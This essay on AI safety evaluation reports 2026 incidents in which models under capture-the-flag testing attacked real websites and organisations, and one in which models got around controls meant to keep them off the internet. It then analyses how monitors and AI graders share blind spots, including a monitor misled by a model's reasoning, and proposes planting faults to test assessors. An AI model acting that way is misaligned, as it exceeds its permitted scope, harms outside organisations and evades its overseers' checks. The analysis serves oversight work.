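The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of information hidden in a simulated network. Developers switch off some safeguards for such tests to measure what the model can do without them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online. In one scenario, the name Irregular chose for a fictional company also belonged to a real website, and some models that couldn't reach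 the fictional target went after the real one.

| Developer | Real systems reached | When it happened | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents involving four models | One in January, the others from April | 30 July; the January incident on 9 September |
| OpenAI | One website | By late July | 4 August |
| Meta | One outside organisation | By early August | 5 or 6 August |
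| Google | Three companies | May | 18 September |

Sources differ by a day on when Meta disclosed its incident. A letter from the U.S. Senate (2026) gives 5 August, while *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) says Meta confirmed a press report on 6 August. Google was the last to disclose, although Irregular says it had told all the relevant developers by late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The public therefore learned of the incidents one company at a time over seven weeks (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*), and for much of that time they looked like separate breakouts.

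Some of Irregular's tests had an open connection as early as January, and nobody noticed until late July. Anthropic only began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents across six of them. It could at first reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about the incident involving OpenAI's models.

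Anthropic's review used AI agents to search the transcripts, and they missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across this set in August while preparing files for METR, and in it found the January incident, about seven months after it happened. Anthropic then first scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This turned up no further cases of similar severity.

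Rare events like these are hard to find by reading samples. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so a reviewer choosing transcripts at random would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Testing whether the machines could reach the internet would have taken minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have checked the connections before the tests began or monitored the logs as they ran.

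Each developer could have checked Irregular's work, so there should have been several chances to catch the mistake. But a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had never fully agreed on the test procedures and safeguards, which left them with different expectations. If a developer assumes the testing firm has closed the connection, and the firm assumes the developer knows it is open, neither has a reason to check, so adding a fifth developer with the same assumption wouldn't have helped.

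Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, attributes the clash of names to "human oversight", says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and describes the disclosures as "not materially separate incidents". It also says the problem came from a single test scenario. This claim fits the clash of names, which seems to have affected models from at least three developers, but it conflicts with Anthropic's report, in which each of the first three incidents had a different scenario.

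Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a shared root cause are still separate incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He is right, because each affected organisation had its own losses. He also complained that outside readers couldn't test anything in Irregular's post, which gave no total number of incidents. Adding up the developers' disclosures doesn't produce a reliable total either, because models from different companies sometimes targeted the same website.

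### Why the Hugging Face attack was a separate failure

Several news reports include OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in this group. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) presents it as the first case, and The Next Web (2026) does much the same in an article that calls Irregular a "single point of failure".

OpenAI's own documents contradict this. In its 4 August post about the Irregular incident, OpenAI (2026) states that the incident was separate from the Hugging Face attack. According to the company's later technical report, the Hugging Face attack took place in an OpenAI internal evaluation environment, where the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. Irregular's tests had no such controls.

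The UK's AI Security Institute had a third kind of failure that summer. It had deliberately given models internet access so they could download tools, but hadn't clearly told them how they could use that access. Of the 19 unsanctioned events it found, two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. The institute's test began on 25 July, and three days later its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff contained the activity within about an hour.

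Three organisations with separate computer systems failed in different ways in the same summer, but their failures may have had something in common. Anthropic hadn't told Claude which systems were off limits in Irregular's exercises, and the institute had left its rules on internet use vague. Both assumed the model would treat the exercise as an exercise. A developer that replaced Irregular with another firm would have avoided the open connection, but not necessarily this assumption.

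The institute caught its problem in days because it monitored network traffic, which reveals an outside connection regardless of what the model writes about it. Using a different kind of evidence seems to have mattered more than having another organisation review test results. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no sign of agents hacking outsiders. That is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic's initial scan had missed an incident.

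Relying on one firm also meant that several developers' testing suffered at once. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing a source, that Irregular paused the affected evaluations, then cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Irregular says that some tests become less realistic without the internet, because real attackers use it. But one firm could repair the fault for all its customers and warn them within days, while four firms with separate mistakes might have taken much longer to find them all.

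### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1980s, computer scientists tested a similar hope, that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Some safety-critical systems run several such programs, all written from the same specification, and follow the majority. If the teams make unrelated mistakes, two programs will almost never be wrong at the same moment.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a simple missile-defence program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs.

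Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right about 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with only about 130 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed.

In the published counts, a single program failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million, and a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. Putting these figures into the formula for two assessors, and treating the programs as equally reliable, gives a correlation of roughly 0.02. Independent failures would coincide on only about 0.5 inputs in a million (p²), so nearly all the joint failures come from the term containing ρ. When each check rarely fails, even a slight positive correlation makes the estimate from independence far too low. This matters for catastrophic risks, where people would like to multiply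 several small probabilities to get a tiny one.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment*, found that many of the shared failures came from mistakes the programmers had made independently. Some had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors that happened to cause failures on the same unusual inputs. Some parts of the problem were harder than others. AI assessors working independently may likewise miss the same deceptive model, because deception is hard to detect.

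The experiment still supports using several programs rather than relying on one. Based on the same counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, roughly a nineteenth of the rate for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one problem. Professional programmers working on a larger problem might share more or fewer mistakes. AI assessors can also choose their own questions, whereas the students all worked from one specification.

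### When AI models do the checking

Assessors increasingly use AI models to grade answers and read logs, so two organisations with different staff may still get their judgements from similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time.

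Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying a second model from a competitor would therefore help less than one might expect.

The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't measure how often that happened, so it is not a value of ρ. When graders can only pass or fail an answer, two wrong verdicts on it are always the same, so what matters is how often both are wrong about the same answer.

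In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how similar models are, adjusting for the agreement expected when both are accurate. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for ability. These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their exact figures are out of date, but the trend they found would make the problem worse in newer models.

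An AI judge can also favour models from its own family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato et al., 2025) compared nine AI judges with human experts on more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers, and those of other models in their families, higher than the quality of the answers justified.

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. Much of the preference was justified. But the models also preferred some of their own wrong answers, and this bias was more pronounced in stronger models when they were wrong. Letting the grader reason at length before its verdict reduced the bias. Safety judgements can rarely be checked this way, so an assessor usually can't separate justified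 preference from bias as clearly as this study did.

Anthropic's investigation of the Irregular incidents found in September 2026 that a monitor could repeat the mistake of the model it was checking. Anthropic tested whether several kinds of monitor would have caught the three main incidents. One kind, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the reasoning led it to wrongly conclude, as the model had, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors caught such behaviour reliably, and the request filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents.

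Suppose five developers use AI to watch for a certain kind of sabotage, and each monitor has a 10 per cent chance of missing it. The expected number of unprotected developers is 0.5, whether the monitors fail independently or all five developers use one company's monitor that works everywhere or fails everywhere. But the chance that all five are unprotected at once is 10 per cent with the shared monitor and one in 100,000 with independent ones. With separate monitors, a developer whose monitor worked could also warn the others.

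If one company's model grades every developer's safety tests, its blind spots affect the results in every system card, and it may make that company's own models look safer than its rivals' models. A customer comparing the scores could not detect this, because they would all share the same bias. Human experts could re-grade a sample of the answers, which should include some that the model passed, since any unsafe answers it missed would be among those.

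The problem is worse when the model also helps to align other systems. Developers can use one model to write training examples for another, or to score its answers during training so that it learns to give answers that score well. If the scoring model rates confident answers as honest ones, the new model learns to sound confident, and it will pass the safety test with a high mark if the same scoring model runs it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that AI judges favour models trained on data written by the judge or a closely related model.

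A hidden loyalty in the shared model could spread in the same way, although no one has found this in a deployed system. Ordinary errors could spread without the supplier intending it. Users may also be slow to leave, since a model that has shaped both their products and their tests is especially awkward to replace.

There is a good argument for sharing one model if it is much better than the rest. When two graders have different miss rates, p and q, the formula becomes:

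P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Suppose the best grader misses 5 per cent of dangerous answers, the next best misses 20 per cent, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3. Switching to the second best would quadruple the misses. Using both, and having a person review anything either one flags, would cut misses from 5 to about 3.6 per cent. An assessor with a good tool should keep it and add a different one, if it can handle the extra reading.

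### What makes assessors different

Having different names and offices doesn't make assessors fail separately. They need to differ in ways that affect what they can detect.

| Difference | What assessors may all miss without it | How they could vary it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | An ability that the usual questions don't bring out | One tests behaviour, another studies the model's inner workings | Few people can do both well |
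| Tools | A fault in shared test software or a shared grading model | Separate software; a grader from another company | Duplicate engineering |
| Data | A danger outside the public test sets, or a model trained on them | Private questions; records of real work | New questions need checking too |
| Access | Anything the developer left out of the standard package | One gets training records, another interviews staff | More outsiders with secrets |
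| Incentives | A fault that nobody gains from reporting | Pay one from a common fund and another through an insurer | Harder contracts and more disputes |

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own tests on its rival's models, which varied the tools and the incentives. But the two companies had similar concerns and worked with similar kinds of AI model.

Of the five kinds of difference between assessors, different methods are probably the most valuable when the danger is deception, since a model that has learned to behave well in conversation may not have changed internally. Different tools would have mattered more for a mistake like Irregular's. A developer can't know in advance which kind of difference it will need, so it has reason to vary more than one.

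An assessor that is poor overall can still be the best addition. In the example with the shared blind spot, two similar assessors miss 11.1 per cent of dangers, and a third of the same kind lowers this to 10.1 per cent. Suppose the developer instead hires someone who misses half of all dangers, but whose misses have nothing to do with the others'. The three together then miss:

11.1% × 0.5 ≈ 5.6%

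Hiring on test scores alone would lead the developer to reject this assessor.

An assessor with a different method usually costs more. Suppose a third team can reuse the existing tests for $300,000, while a team with a new method has to build its own for $900,000. The first team reduces misses by one percentage point, at $300,000 a point, and the second by about 5.6 points, at roughly $160,000 a point. The new method is better value in this example, but it wouldn't be if its misses were highly correlated with the other teams', and buyers rarely know that beforehand.

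If one assessor reports that a model failed a set of research tasks and another reports signs of suppressed ability, somebody also has to decide whether they disagree. New methods produce more false alarms while people learn to use them. The field is so small that staffing five distinct approaches could leave each with too few people to do the work properly. For a low-risk model, one competent assessor and an occasional check by someone with a different method may be the sensible choice.

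Short deadlines can make assessors less likely to fail independently. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations, which usually involve thousands of simulations. A firm working to that deadline will reuse whatever set-up it already has, and a second firm hired on the same terms would probably do the same.

### Measuring the overlap with planted faults

Developers and regulators can estimate how correlated assessors' failures are by planting known faults. They might train hidden goals or concealed abilities into models, remove a page of incident records, or switch off a monitor. Several assessors then examine the same material without conferring, and the organisers record which faults each one missed.

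Suppose they plant 100 faults. Assessor A misses 20, assessor B misses 20, and 12 faults are on both lists. Rearranging the formula gives:

ρ = (0.12 − 0.20²) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5

If the lists had only four faults in common, the estimated correlation would be zero. Each assessor would have the same score in both cases, so the scores alone would not show whether the assessors fail independently, which is what the organisers wanted to know. The same applies to Anthropic's monitors. One kind missed the Mythos 5 incident, and another, which blocks dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code, would have stopped two of the three main incidents. Whether the two work well together depends on which incident the second would have missed.

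A hundred faults are barely enough to estimate how strongly two assessors' misses are correlated. If both assessors miss the same 12, the true rate of shared misses could easily be between about 6 and 18 per cent, corresponding to correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. With 400 faults and the same proportions, the range narrows to about 0.3 to 0.7. Nobody is likely to train 400 models with separate hidden goals, but altered records and misconfigured test machines are much easier to produce. Organisers could plant many of those and a few models with hidden goals, and report the two groups separately, because an assessor who is good at noticing a missing log may be no good at detecting a concealed ability.

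A mistake like Irregular's would be one of the easiest to plant. The developer could leave a test machine connected to a harmless server it owns, then see which of the testing firm, the developer's staff or a third party reports the connection first. If nobody reports it within a week, all three have the same gap in detection.

Without planted faults, assessors can only compare the real ones they find. Suppose A finds 30 faults and B finds 20, including 15 that A also finds, for 35 different faults between them. A finds three-quarters of B's faults, which suggests that A finds three-quarters of all faults if the two search independently. The total would then be about 40, with five still undiscovered. But if both assessors tend to notice the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones, their overlap will be larger and the estimated total too low, making the search look more complete than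 it is. Planted faults avoid this problem because the organisers know how many they planted.

Organisers can only plant faults they have imagined, however. The people designing the faults may belong to the same community as the assessors and share its assumptions, in which case the measured correlation will be too low. Organisers could ask people from other fields, such as fraud or aircraft accident investigators, to design some of the faults. They could also reuse real failures that surprised everyone, including the Irregular transcripts, after removing details that would give the answer away. Each real failure is useful only until the assessors have learned to look for it.
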